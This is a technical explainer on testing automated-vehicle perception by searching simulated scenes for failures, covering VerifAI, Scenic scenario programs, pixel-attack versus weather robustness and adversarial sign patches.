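# Testing vehicle perception by searching simulated scenes for failures

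## What falsification in simulation is and what it needs

Falsification tests a system by searching for a situation in which it fails. The tester states a property that the system should always have, such as that a car stops before every stop sign, and a program tries different situations until it finds one that violates the property, called a counterexample. For automated vehicles, the search usually takes place in a simulator, where the program can thicken the fog or park a van in front of the sign without endangering anyone. Falsification comes from formal methods, the part of computer science in which researchers write requirements in mathematical form and check systems against them. Engineers used it on control systems before anyone applied it to neural networks.

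Most automated driving systems work in stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects, lanes and signs. Planning uses these to choose a path and a speed, and control converts the choice into steering and braking. A perception error can affect both later stages, but how much harm it does depends on how they respond and on the driving situation. On a dry road at 30 mph, a car that detects a stop sign at 80 metres instead of 90 can still stop easily, but detecting it at 20 metres instead of 30 leaves too little room to stop.

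### Why road miles are not enough

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, how far a fleet of cars would have to drive to show that it is safe. American roads see 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet's true rate were that high, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its rate is lower than the human one. This would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only putting a ceiling on it, would take some 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

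By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. A fleet's mileage can therefore be enough to assess injury risk after the fact, though Waymo still considers its own too small for a significant result on deaths. The mileage is less useful for testing perception because it pools many software releases, which makes it weak evidence about the next one. It also covers only the conditions in which the fleet happened to drive, and none of Waymo's current cities gets appreciable snow. Dense fog, a low sun and a half-hidden stop sign may occur together only a few times in such a record, or never, but a tester can create that combination in a simulator at any time.

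### The loop

VerifAI is a software toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, for running this search. According to Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, the user must supply a simulator, a runnable model of the system under test (perception network, controller and vehicle dynamics), a model of the surroundings, and the property to check. The toolkit treats the simulator as a black box that takes in a setting and returns a record of the run.

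A stop sign makes the steps concrete. A car approaches it on a straight road at 30 mph. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, chose this case because a stored map may not list a temporary sign near roadworks or a school bus, which leaves the car to rely on its sensors. They compute the distance needed to stop as

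d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. With a reaction time of one second the car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet (f = 0.25). The braking term is close to the physical limit for the surface, so a car that recognises the sign later than this cannot rescue itself by braking harder.

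The tester first chooses the semantic parameters, which are the numbers or categories that describe the scene, such as the fog density, the height of the sun, the share of the sign behind a branch, and the state of the sign's paint. In this example, the road is dry in every scene. The allowed combinations of parameter values make up the semantic space, which VerifAI's developers call the abstract feature space. A scenario program, written in a language such as Scenic, can define that space and a probability distribution over it.

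In one pass through the loop, with invented figures, a sampler draws a setting: fog at 40% of the simulator's maximum, the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a branch over a fifth of the sign, and faded paint. VerifAI sends the setting to the simulator, which builds the street and renders the camera images of the approach. The network first detects the sign at 40 metres, the controller brakes, and the simulator returns the whole trajectory. A monitor checks the trajectory against the property and computes a satisfaction value, which is positive if the run met the property and negative if it did not. Here the value can be the distance to spare, 40 − 25.8 = 14.2 metres, so the run passes.

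That value also goes back to the sampler. An active sampler uses it to choose the next setting, while a passive one, such as a uniform random sampler, ignores it. Suppose an active sampler moves towards thicker fog and a lower sun, and the network now first detects the sign at 22 metres. The car passes the sign at about 17 mph and stops 3.8 metres beyond it. This is a counterexample with a satisfaction value of −3.8. VerifAI adds it as a row in an error table, which has a column for each semantic parameter. Once the table has enough rows, the tester can look for what they have in common, and the sampler can use the table to focus on regions where failures cluster.

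If the road in the first setting is wet and the network still detects the sign at 40 metres, the satisfaction value drops from 14.2 to −10.7, although perception did as well as before. No search of the space described above could have found this failure, because the tester had fixed the road as dry.

Searches can find failures in scenes that a tester might not have thought to try. In one demonstration by Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones, and the search could change the positions of the objects, the vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the car's perception network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car began changing lanes too late and crashed.

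*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied the loop to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing prototype. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a controller steers using that estimate. The researchers varied six parameters: the aircraft's starting position (two numbers), its heading, the type of cloud, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the line and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. In more than 4,000 runs it managed this 55% of the time, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When the researchers reran the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft passed every time, so the fault lay in perception.

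### Open loop and closed loop

All of these are closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what its sensors record next. A car that brakes early for the stop sign approaches it more slowly and gets more images of it. In an open-loop test, the system processes fixed inputs, such as a recorded approach, and its outputs don't affect them. Vassilev and colleagues propose a criterion that needs only an open-loop test. They plot detection confidence, averaged over several networks, against distance from the sign, and check whether the average exceeds a threshold while the car still has room to stop. Fog and a low sun degraded the networks' performance most.

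Open-loop tests isolate perception but do not show how its errors affect the car's driving. If detection of a stop sign flickers on and off, a recording cannot show whether the planner would release the brakes. Closed-loop tests can hide perception errors, since a car may still stop for a sign that its network missed if the map lists it. VerifAI's developers chose the closed loop largely because the property to be checked is easier to specify. They consider a formal specification of perception extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write, since it would have to define which arrangements of pixels amount to a stop sign. The requirement that the car halt before the sign is easy to write down and check.

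### Where the method came from

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) were, as far as they knew, the first to falsify such properties for a closed-loop system containing a neural network. They tested whether an automatic emergency braking system always kept the car more than 5 metres from an obstacle ahead. A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, too many to search, so they split the problem. They first analysed the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Where the car is safe with both or unsafe with both, the classifier makes no difference. For example, a car that rounds a bend at 30 mph and finds a stop sign 15 metres ahead could not stop in time even with perfect perception. They searched only the remaining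 region for images that the real network misclassified, then checked in the full simulation whether those mistakes led to a violation.

Searching simulated scenes requires a way to describe them. Drawing each object's position independently produces nonsensical scenes, with cars facing sideways or occupying the same spot. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019; early version 2018) introduced a programming language in which a short program defines a distribution over plausible scenes. About twenty lines are enough for bumper-to-bumper traffic. In 2019, VerifAI combined Scenic with a set of search algorithms. However, a Scenic program fixed its distribution in advance, while an active sampler changes what it draws as results come in. In the TaxiNet work, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues resolved this mismatch by letting an outside sampler set chosen parameters of the program.

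### Existence, frequency and proof

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three tasks that readers of test results often confuse. Let x be a setting, f(x) what happens in it, and ψ the required property. Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) violates ψ, such as an allowed combination of fog and sun in which the car runs a stop sign. Failure probability estimation takes x from a model of how often each setting occurs, ideally the exposure distribution of real driving, and computes the probability that f(x) violates ψ. It can estimate, for example, what share of the stop signs it meets in a year the car will run. Verification seeks a proof that f(x) satisfies ψ for every allowed x, for example that the car never runs a stop sign in any allowed setting. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer,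 Katz and colleagues) covers these tasks in much the same order.

The 45% failure rate in the TaxiNet figures depends on the scenario program as well as the aircraft. The program spread the time of day evenly from 6 am to 6 pm, made it rain in a third of the runs and started the aircraft up to 30 degrees askew. Real taxiing would give a different rate, although a search result like this is easily mistaken for a frequency. By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate a frequency in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. From simulation and test-track runs, they put the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. That is about a thousand times the human rate.

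Proving a system correct is harder still. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia did not expect to prove their systems correct, so they ran their search until it found a violation or exhausted its budget.

One valid counterexample refutes a universal claim such as "The car stops in every allowed setting", no matter how many other runs went well. To be valid, the counterexample must come from a setting that the claim covers, and the violation must be a failure that matters. If the claim is about the real car, the failure must also occur in the corresponding real situation, where the outcome can differ from the simulated one (the sim-to-real gap). Even a valid counterexample reveals little about the other ways the car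 might fail, because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the car runs the stop sign only when fog, sun, branch and paint are each in the worst tenth of their range. Those settings make up one ten-thousandth of the space, so 1,000 uniform random draws have about a 90% chance of missing them all. Corso and colleagues count a system as safe if no failure appears after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, so the verdict depends almost entirely on what counts as adequate. They note that proving by sampling that no failure exists may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs.

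Random sampling can put an upper bound on the probability of failure even when it finds no failures. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles also works for simulated runs. If 299 independent runs produce no failure, they show at 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1% for settings from the same distribution. An active sampler is usually better at finding failures, but each of its draws depends on earlier results, so the runs are not independent and the formula does not apply. A tester whose active search finds no failures therefore needs a separate argument that the search would probably have found one if it existed.

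## Choosing between pixel changes and scene changes

A tester can challenge the stop-sign network by altering the camera image directly, or by altering the street and letting the simulator render a new image. Altering the image needs no simulator, and researchers have standard tools for it. Networks that withstand small pixel changes also tend to withstand noise and the slight differences between neighbouring video frames. But most of the evidence suggests that this robustness is a poor guide to how well a network handles changes in position or misleading shadows, and probably also changes in weather and light, such as fog or a low sun. Much of the evidence comes from networks that classify everyday photographs. The few results on driving networks are less substantial but agree with these findings.

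### What a pixel budget allows

Security researchers use the term threat model for a statement of what an attacker may do. In the pixel-norm threat model, the attacker may replace an image x with any image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. Cameras usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move up or down by at most 8 steps, which people hardly notice. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker spend most of the budget on a few pixels.

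The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program computes how the network's error depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, returns any value outside the budget to within it, and repeats, often 20 times. Adversarial training runs the attack during training so the network learns to give the right answer on attacked images. A certificate is a proof that no image within the budget changes the network's output.

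Fog lies far outside such a budget. It mixes the light from an object with light that the air scatters towards the camera, and a standard formula gives the recorded value as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where J is the value on a clear day, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the density of the fog. Suppose the green value on the red face of the stop sign is 20 and the fog has a brightness of 200. If visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and for a sign 40 metres away t is 0.30. The green value then rises from 20 to about 146. That is a change of 126 steps, nearly sixteen times the budget. To keep the change within 8 steps, visibility would have to be at least 2.6 kilometres, and meteorologists speak of fog only below 1 kilometre.

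A budget of 8 steps also rules out dusk. If the light halves and the camera does not compensate, a pixel value of 200 drops to about 100, but the budget allows a drop of only 8, or 4%. A one-pixel shift, which a slight dip of the car's nose might cause, exceeds the budget too. At the edge of a white letter on the sign, a red pixel becomes white, and its green value rises from 20 to perhaps 230. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that although images close in a pixel norm look alike, images can also look alike when they are far apart in it.

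A pixel budget allows a vast number of images that no weather could produce, and it excludes nearly all the images that weather does produce. Neither robustness to pixel changes nor robustness to weather logically implies the other. In practice, one could still predict the other if the same networks tended to do well on both.

### What counts as a failure in a scene

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), by some of the researchers who went on to build VerifAI, proposed basing the analysis of adversarial inputs on a semantic space and a property of the whole system, both of which VerifAI's loop also uses. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines such inputs formally. A function μ(s, s′) measures how similar two scenes are in the semantic space S. An input is adversarial if it leads a system M_f, which uses the network f, to violate the system's specification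 φ.

Switching from pixel changes to scene changes alters both the measure of distance and the test for failure. Under the pixel-norm definition, a single frame in which the network misreads the stop sign is a failure, even if the network reads the next frame correctly and the car stops with room to spare. The semantic definition doesn't count this as a failure. Its drawback is that the distance μ has no natural unit. A budget of 8/255 means the same thing for every pixel, but physics doesn't determine how many degrees of sun altitude equal a tenth more fog, so the tester has to decide and defend the choice.

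### Networks tested both ways

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports on 61 object detectors, which draw boxes around things, and 76 segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Its developers attacked the networks with PGD and similar methods, and separately ran them on images with artificial noise, blur, fog, snow and other corruptions. They compared each network's worst score under attack with its worst score under any corruption at medium severity.

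The developers found no correlation for the detectors, but almost every detector failed under a few of the corruptions, chiefly fog and motion blur computed from the depth of the scene. The developers concede that the worst-case scores were so low that they hardly allow a conclusion. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 made nearly all the segmentation networks fail, which left no differences to correlate. These networks withstood ℓ2 attacks somewhat better. The developers describe the correlation for those attacks as positive but not strong in their main discussion, as strong in their summary table, and as not high in an appendix. The safest reading is that the link is weak for segmentation and unresolved for detection. A tester who wants to rank networks by pixel robustness should use an attack budget that some of them withstand.

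Raw scores also have a confounder, because a better network tends to do better on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this in a study of 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on a harder set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second classifier is ahead on both sets but loses far more between them. The researchers took 78 classifiers that had no special robustness training and fitted a curve β, which predicts accuracy on the harder set (acc₂) from accuracy on the ordinary one (acc₁). They defined the effective robustness of a classifier f as

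ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

which is the accuracy it achieves beyond what its ordinary score predicts.

Their main harder test set was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test images. Effective robustness on it had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to pixel-norm attacks, which is almost no relationship, and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions. Several classifiers resisted the attacks well but gained little or nothing on the new photographs, so low scores across the board cannot explain the result. ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate fog or dusk, so the result does not measure the kind of scene changes a falsification tool makes. But if pixel robustness does not predict how a classifier performs after a mild change of photographs, there is little reason to expect it to predict performance under a low sun.

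Engstrom and colleagues tested image changes that were closer to a change of scene. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, roughly what happens when a camera tilts or an object sits off-centre. They tried a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the network as correct only if it was right on all of them. The figures below are for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

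| Images and training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 6.0% |

Training against pixel attacks raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by twelve. It made the MNIST digit classifier much worse, cutting its worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 89.8% to 34.1%.

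Pixel-attack tools also work poorly on scene parameters. When Engstrom and colleagues used a gradient method like PGD to choose the rotation and shift for the standard CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy was still 62.7%. Accuracy fell to 20.1% with the worst of ten random tries and to 2.8% with a full grid search. The gradient method got stuck because the network's error has many small peaks as the angle and position change. A tester who uses a standard pixel-attack tool on scene parameters could therefore conclude that the network is far safer than it is, even with only three parameters to search.

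### Shadows that look like lane markings

Lane detection provides the most direct evidence on driving networks. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied "environmental illusions", ordinary road features that resemble or hide lane markings, such as tyre marks, repaired cracks, the shadow of a fence, or the reflection of a streetlight in a puddle. They built 94 editable scenes in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, covering 14 types of illusion at five levels of severity. The illusions reduced the accuracy of five lane detectors by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and shadows caused the largest drop, at 7.4 points.

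The researchers then retrained two of the detectors with several existing defences. PGD adversarial training, the pixel-norm defence, made the detectors 1.45% less accurate on the illusions than ordinary training. Other general-purpose methods, such as blanking out parts of the training images, typically gained less than 1.5%. The researchers' own method gained 3.76%. It finds the regions that wrongly attracted a detector's attention in difficult images and blends them into the training set. The sample of two detectors is small and the loss from adversarial training is slight, but the results give no evidence that pixel-norm training protects against misleading shadows.

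*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor benchmark, LanEvil++. It adds two newer lane detectors and four vision-language models for driving, which answer questions about a video of the road. The average loss for lane detectors barely changed, at 5.3 points, but the loss rose from 2.5 points at the mildest severity to 19.1 at the highest. The range a tester allows for a parameter can therefore matter as much as the choice of parameter.

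The ranking of hazards also depends on the network. Shadows were the most harmful condition for the lane detectors but the least harmful for the vision-language models, which lost only 0.6 points on a score that measures how well their answers match the reference. Those models lost 3.5 points when pedestrians and vehicles blocked the view. A list of dangerous conditions drawn up for one system is therefore a poor guide to the dangers for another. Combining illusions does more harm than a single illusion, but less than the sum of their separate effects. One lane detector lost an average of 7.5 points to single illusions and 8.9 to pairs.

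Some of these effects also appear outside the simulator. In the 2024 study, a lane detector trained on real highway images lost between 7.5 and 13.6 points on 1,400 real photographs of illusions, and shadows again caused the largest drop. In the 2026 study, a small wheeled robot that steered with a lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs on a tabletop road without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. Neither study tested a pixel-norm attack and an illusion on the same complete driving system, so the comparison for closed-loop driving is inferred from tests of the networks alone.

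### Editing photographs instead of rendering scenes

As a middle option, a tester can change the content of a scene without a simulator by editing photographs. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) started from labelled photographs in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken from a car. Its program edited each photograph and its labels together, either pasting in a car or a pedestrian from another photograph or recolouring a car that was already there. The edited labels give the right answer for the new image, so nobody has to spend the 90 minutes or more it takes to label such an image by hand.

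Researchers ran 150,000 edited images through five leading segmentation networks and found 1,210 cases in which a network scored at least one percentage point lower than on the original image. Added cars caused 877 of these cases, added pedestrians 280, and recoloured cars only 53. Recolouring a car changes as many pixels as pasting the same car into another photograph, and most colours change them by well over 8/255, yet it caused far fewer failures. The meaning of an edit predicted failures much better than the number of pixels it altered. In one case, pasting a pedestrian in front of a bus led a network to label the bus as a train.

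For four of the five networks, the researchers judged that 47% to 75% of the failures in which the score fell by 5 to 10 points were false alarms, because the edited image could not have come from a real street. Some cars were the wrong size for their position, others stood on top of a person, and none of the added objects cast a shadow. A reviewer can dismiss such an image in a few seconds, so a few hundred candidates are manageable, but the raw count is not a failure rate. The method also cannot do what the stop-sign example requires, because it keeps the sun and weather of the original photograph and works only in open loop.

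### Where the two kinds of robustness agree

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue from theory and experiment that a classifier's errors on images with random noise and its weakness to pixel attacks are signs of the same problem.

Geometry shows why errors under random noise and errors under small, well-aimed pixel changes should be linked. Suppose that independent random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every colour value, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat near the image. If the boundary lies at distance D in the ℓ2 norm, the network errs on a share Φ(−D/σ) of the noisy images, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary at D = 2.33σ. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a typical noisy copy lies about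 388σ from the original, more than 160 times as far as the nearest error. An occasional failure under noise thus implies that a very small, well-aimed change will also cause one, and pushing the boundary away helps against both. The argument does not extend to fog, which moves the whole image a long way in one particular direction.

Video is another point of agreement. Taori and colleagues scored classifiers by their worst answer within about 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained classifiers scored higher than their ordinary accuracy would predict, by 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. This is relevant to flickering stop-sign detections. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy so much that, among classifiers of one common design, the adversarially trained ones still did worse on these frames than those trained without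 it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

Artificial corruptions fall between pixel attacks and real conditions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares how segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes score on artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average score over all corruptions correlated very strongly with the ACDC score, and the paper concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy. The figures don't fully support this conclusion, because they compare raw scores, and part of the correlation may only mean that better networks are better everywhere. Artificial fog and artificial brightness each correlated only weakly with the ACDC score. A tester can use artificial corruptions to discard weak networks before a computationally intensive search, but should not treat artificial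 fog on a photograph as a test of driving in fog.

### Which tests to run

The tester should choose based on the claim they want to make. To support the claim that the car stops for signs in fog and low sun, they need to search over scenes. A certificate at 8/255 for the camera frame taken 40 metres from the sign would hold for every one of an enormous number of images, but in the example above it would cover haze only down to a visibility of 2.6 kilometres, so the tester would learn almost nothing about fog from it alone.

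Pixel-norm tests are appropriate if an attacker might alter the image digitally between the camera and the network. They also take little enough compute to repeat on every new version of the network, and they give an early warning of sensitivity to sensor noise. Physical attacks on the street, such as stickers or projected images, need separate tests because they change a few pixels by far more than any small perturbation limit allows.

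A search over scenes identifies the conditions of a failure that an engineer can act on, such as the fog density and the sun's height at which the car overran the line. But it covers only the parameters that the tester included, as the wet road in the first example showed. A pixel attack can use any pattern of small pixel changes that causes the network to make errors, including patterns that no scene parameter describes.

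Testing both pixel and scene changes makes most sense when the scene search finds settings that the car passes only narrowly. Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel attacks with rotations and shifts and found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up, so a network that already does poorly on a scene may tolerate little added noise. Suppose the car stops at a stop sign with one metre to spare in moderate fog at dusk, when a camera typically raises its gain and produces a noisier image. The tester can attack the frames from that run with a small budget, such as 2/255. If the network no longer detects the sign, the next step is to rerun the car's approach in closed loop with realistic random noise instead, because a PGD pattern is a worst case that a real sensor will almost never produce. If the car then overruns the line, the scene search should vary sensor noise along with the fog and the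 sun.

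## Writing the assumptions as a scenario program

Before searching over scenes, the tester has to write down exactly which streets, weather and road users the search covers. A description such as "fog, a low sun and a sign partly hidden by a branch" leaves open how thick the fog can get, whether it can occur under a high sun, and how much of the sign the branch hides. In Scenic, the tester specifies these details in a short program.

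### A program for the stop sign

The program below describes the running example in Scenic 3 syntax, for the driving simulator CARLA. Its numbers are invented.

```
param map = localPath('straight_street.xodr')
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
from stop_test import StopSign, Branch, SystemUnderTest

fog = Range(0, 60)
sun = Range(0, 40)
param fog_density = fog, sun_altitude = sun

startLane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
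ego = new Car on startLane.centerline,
    with behavior SystemUnderTest(target_speed=13.4)

spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for 130
sign = new StopSign right of spot by Range(2, 4),
    facing 180 deg relative to spot,
    with paint Discrete({'new': 6, 'faded': 3, 'defaced': 1})
branch = new Branch beyond sign by (Range(-0.6, 0.6), -0.5, 0)

require spot in road
require[0.5] sun < 10
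```

The first two lines load a map, here a straight street with one lane each way, and the library that connects Scenic to CARLA. The third imports what the tester has to supply: a stop sign with adjustable paint, a branch, and a behaviour that hands control of the car to the system under test.

`Range(0, 60)` draws the fog density evenly between 0 and 60 percent of CARLA's maximum. The sun's height above the horizon varies from 0 to 40 degrees in the same way. The `param` line stores both as global parameters so that each gets its own column in the error table. Fremont and colleagues note that global parameters have no meaning inside Scenic, which only passes them on. According to CARLA's documentation, its Scenic interface reads one parameter called `weather`, which holds either a preset name or a dictionary of values. The tester therefore needs a few lines of interface code to copy the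 two numbers into the weather settings.

`ego` is Scenic's name for the vehicle at the centre of the scenario. It starts at a random point along one of the two lanes and reaches 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) well before the sign. `spot` is a point with a direction, 130 metres further along the road. The sign stands to the right of `spot`, facing the car, with its near edge 2 to 4 metres from the middle of the lane. Phrases such as `right of` and `facing` are specifiers. A tester can write them in any order because Scenic works out the dependencies itself. For example, it uses the sign's width to place the near edge. The sign's paint is new, faded or defaced, with weights of 6, 3 and 1 respectively.

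Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* defines `beyond` along the line of sight from the car, so the negative distance puts the branch half a metre in front of the sign. The program sets the branch's position, which determines how much of the sign it hides. If both are rectangles, with the sign 76 cm wide and the branch 40 cm, the branch hides just over half the sign in 30% of draws and none of it in 3%. Sampling positions evenly therefore does not sample occlusion evenly, so the tester should log the hidden share itself.

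### From the program to a distribution

Fremont and colleagues define exactly which distribution a Scenic program stands for. Let p₀(x) be the probability of drawing scene x if Scenic ignored every `require` line, and let R be the set of scenes that meet all the hard requirements. These include some that Scenic adds by default, for example that objects must not overlap. The distribution is then

p(x) = p₀(x) / P₀(R) if x is in R, and 0 otherwise

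where P₀(R) is the probability that a scene drawn without requirements happens to meet them. Scenic samples from this distribution by rejection: it draws a scene, checks the requirements, and draws again if the scene fails. On average this takes 1 / P₀(R) attempts.

In the stop-sign program, `require spot in road` discards scenes in which the car starts too close to the end of the street. On a 400-metre street, 270 metres of starting positions qualify, so Scenic needs about 1.5 attempts per scene on average. On a 140-metre street it needs 14. On a 120-metre street no scene qualifies. Scenic's *Scene Generation* warns that rejection sampling would run forever in such a case, but by default the function that generates scenes stops after a fixed number of attempts.

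A tester can easily write an impossible requirement by accident. For example, the `can see` operator has a default range of 50 metres, according to Scenic's *Syntax Guide*. The sign is 130 metres away, so adding `require ego can see sign` would make Scenic reject every scene until the tester gave the car a larger `visibleDistance`. The operator checks only geometry, so fog does not affect its result.

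Rejection usually takes little time. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts for any reasonable scenario, which took a few seconds. In some cases, first removing regions that could not produce a valid scene cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) connected Scenic to the driving system Autoware and found that drawing a scene took less than 0.1 seconds with up to 16 other road users. Running and restarting the simulator and Autoware took most of the time.

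The last line of the program is a soft requirement. For each scene, Scenic decides at random, here with probability 0.5, whether to enforce the requirement, and keeps that decision until it finds a scene. Half of the scenes must therefore have the sun below 10 degrees. A quarter of the remaining scenes also have the sun that low, since angles below 10 degrees make up a quarter of the range. This brings the total share to 62.5%, so the number in brackets is a minimum, not the resulting share.

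### Which scenes, how often, and what happens next

The set of scenes that a program can produce is called its support. Whether a counterexample exists depends only on the support, but the failure rate also depends on the probabilities. Suppose the car overruns the line exactly when fog density exceeds 45. If fog density is drawn from `Range(0, 60)`, the car fails in 25% of scenes. Replacing the range with `TruncatedNormal(15, 15, 0, 60)`, a bell curve around 15 with the same limits, lowers the failure rate to 2.5%, although the support and the possible counterexamples stay the same.

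A hard requirement removes scenes and spreads their probability over the rest. A soft requirement with a probability below 1 keeps every scene but makes some more frequent. With either kind, the weights are still invented, and real ones have to come from weather and traffic records.

A program can also fix how agents behave over time. Alongside the starting scene, Scenic produces a policy, which chooses each agent's actions at every time step from what has happened so far. The simulator's physics turns those actions into movement. A van parked in front of the sign could follow this behaviour:

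```
behavior PullAway(gap):
    while (distance from ego to sign) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The van hides the sign until the car is within `gap` metres of it, then drives off. If the tester writes `PullAway(Range(20, 50))`, then in 19% of runs the van still hides the sign when the car is 25.8 metres away, the stopping distance on dry asphalt. In those runs, a car that keeps to 30 mph until it sees the sign cannot stop in time, even with perfect perception. The error table would then include failures that the network did not cause.

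`require always` makes a condition hold at every time step, and Scenic discards any run that breaks it. Each discarded run wastes a whole simulation, whereas rejecting a scene before simulation wastes only a fraction of a second. If the condition concerns the system under test, it can also hide failures. A tester might write `require always ego in road` to keep the scenes tidy, but this would discard every run in which the car swerved off the road, and the search would report no such failures. Requirements should therefore constrain only the surroundings, with the property that the car must satisfy checked in the monitor.

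### Parameters that an attacker chooses

We can ask how often fog of a given density occurs, but an attacker who sticks a patch on a sign to mislead the network chooses its position. Suppose a patch 20 cm wide can sit anywhere across the sign, so its centre can move over 56 cm, and it fools the network only when its centre is within a strip 3 cm wide. If the position is drawn uniformly, the centre lands in the strip about 5% of the time. An attacker who knows about the strip will use it every time, so the 5% doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

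For such a parameter the program should state only the limits on what the attacker can do, such as the size of the patch and where it can go, and a search should look for the worst case inside them. Scenic marks these parameters with special types:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
patch_x = VerifaiRange(-0.28, 0.28, buckets=20)
patch_design = VerifaiOptions(['A', 'B', 'C'])
```

VerifAI then chooses these values before Scenic draws the rest of the scene. According to the comments in Scenic's source code, VerifAI uses a Halton sampler by default, which covers the range evenly and ignores results, so the marking alone does not produce a worst-case search. Setting the sampler to `'ce'` selects the cross-entropy method, which shifts its draws towards low scores, provided that the tester's code passes each run's satisfaction value back to Scenic. The method divides a range into buckets and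 learns a probability for each. The default of five buckets would make each one 11 cm wide, nearly four times the width of the strip, so the program sets 20.

The sampler also receives a score for each rejected scene. The default is +1, which the cross-entropy method ignores because it learns only from failures. Other active samplers could treat +1 as a comfortable pass, so the tester has to set a suitable value for them by hand.

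If the weather stays random while the sampler searches for a patch position, a harmless patch may get the blame for a failure that thick fog caused. What the tester wants to know is

max over a in A of P(the car fails | a)

where A is the set of patches within the limits and the probability is over natural conditions. To estimate it, the tester can try each patch on the same batch of weather settings and send back the tolerated failure share minus the observed one, which is negative when the patch does too much harm. This still assumes that the attacker takes the weather as it comes. One who can wait for a foggy evening chooses the fog as well, and fog then also belongs among the searched parameters.

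`VerifaiRange` suits any parameter the tester wants to search instead of sample, not just those an attacker controls, as long as nobody treats the share of failed runs as the frequency of failure.

### The same assumptions in OpenSCENARIO DSL

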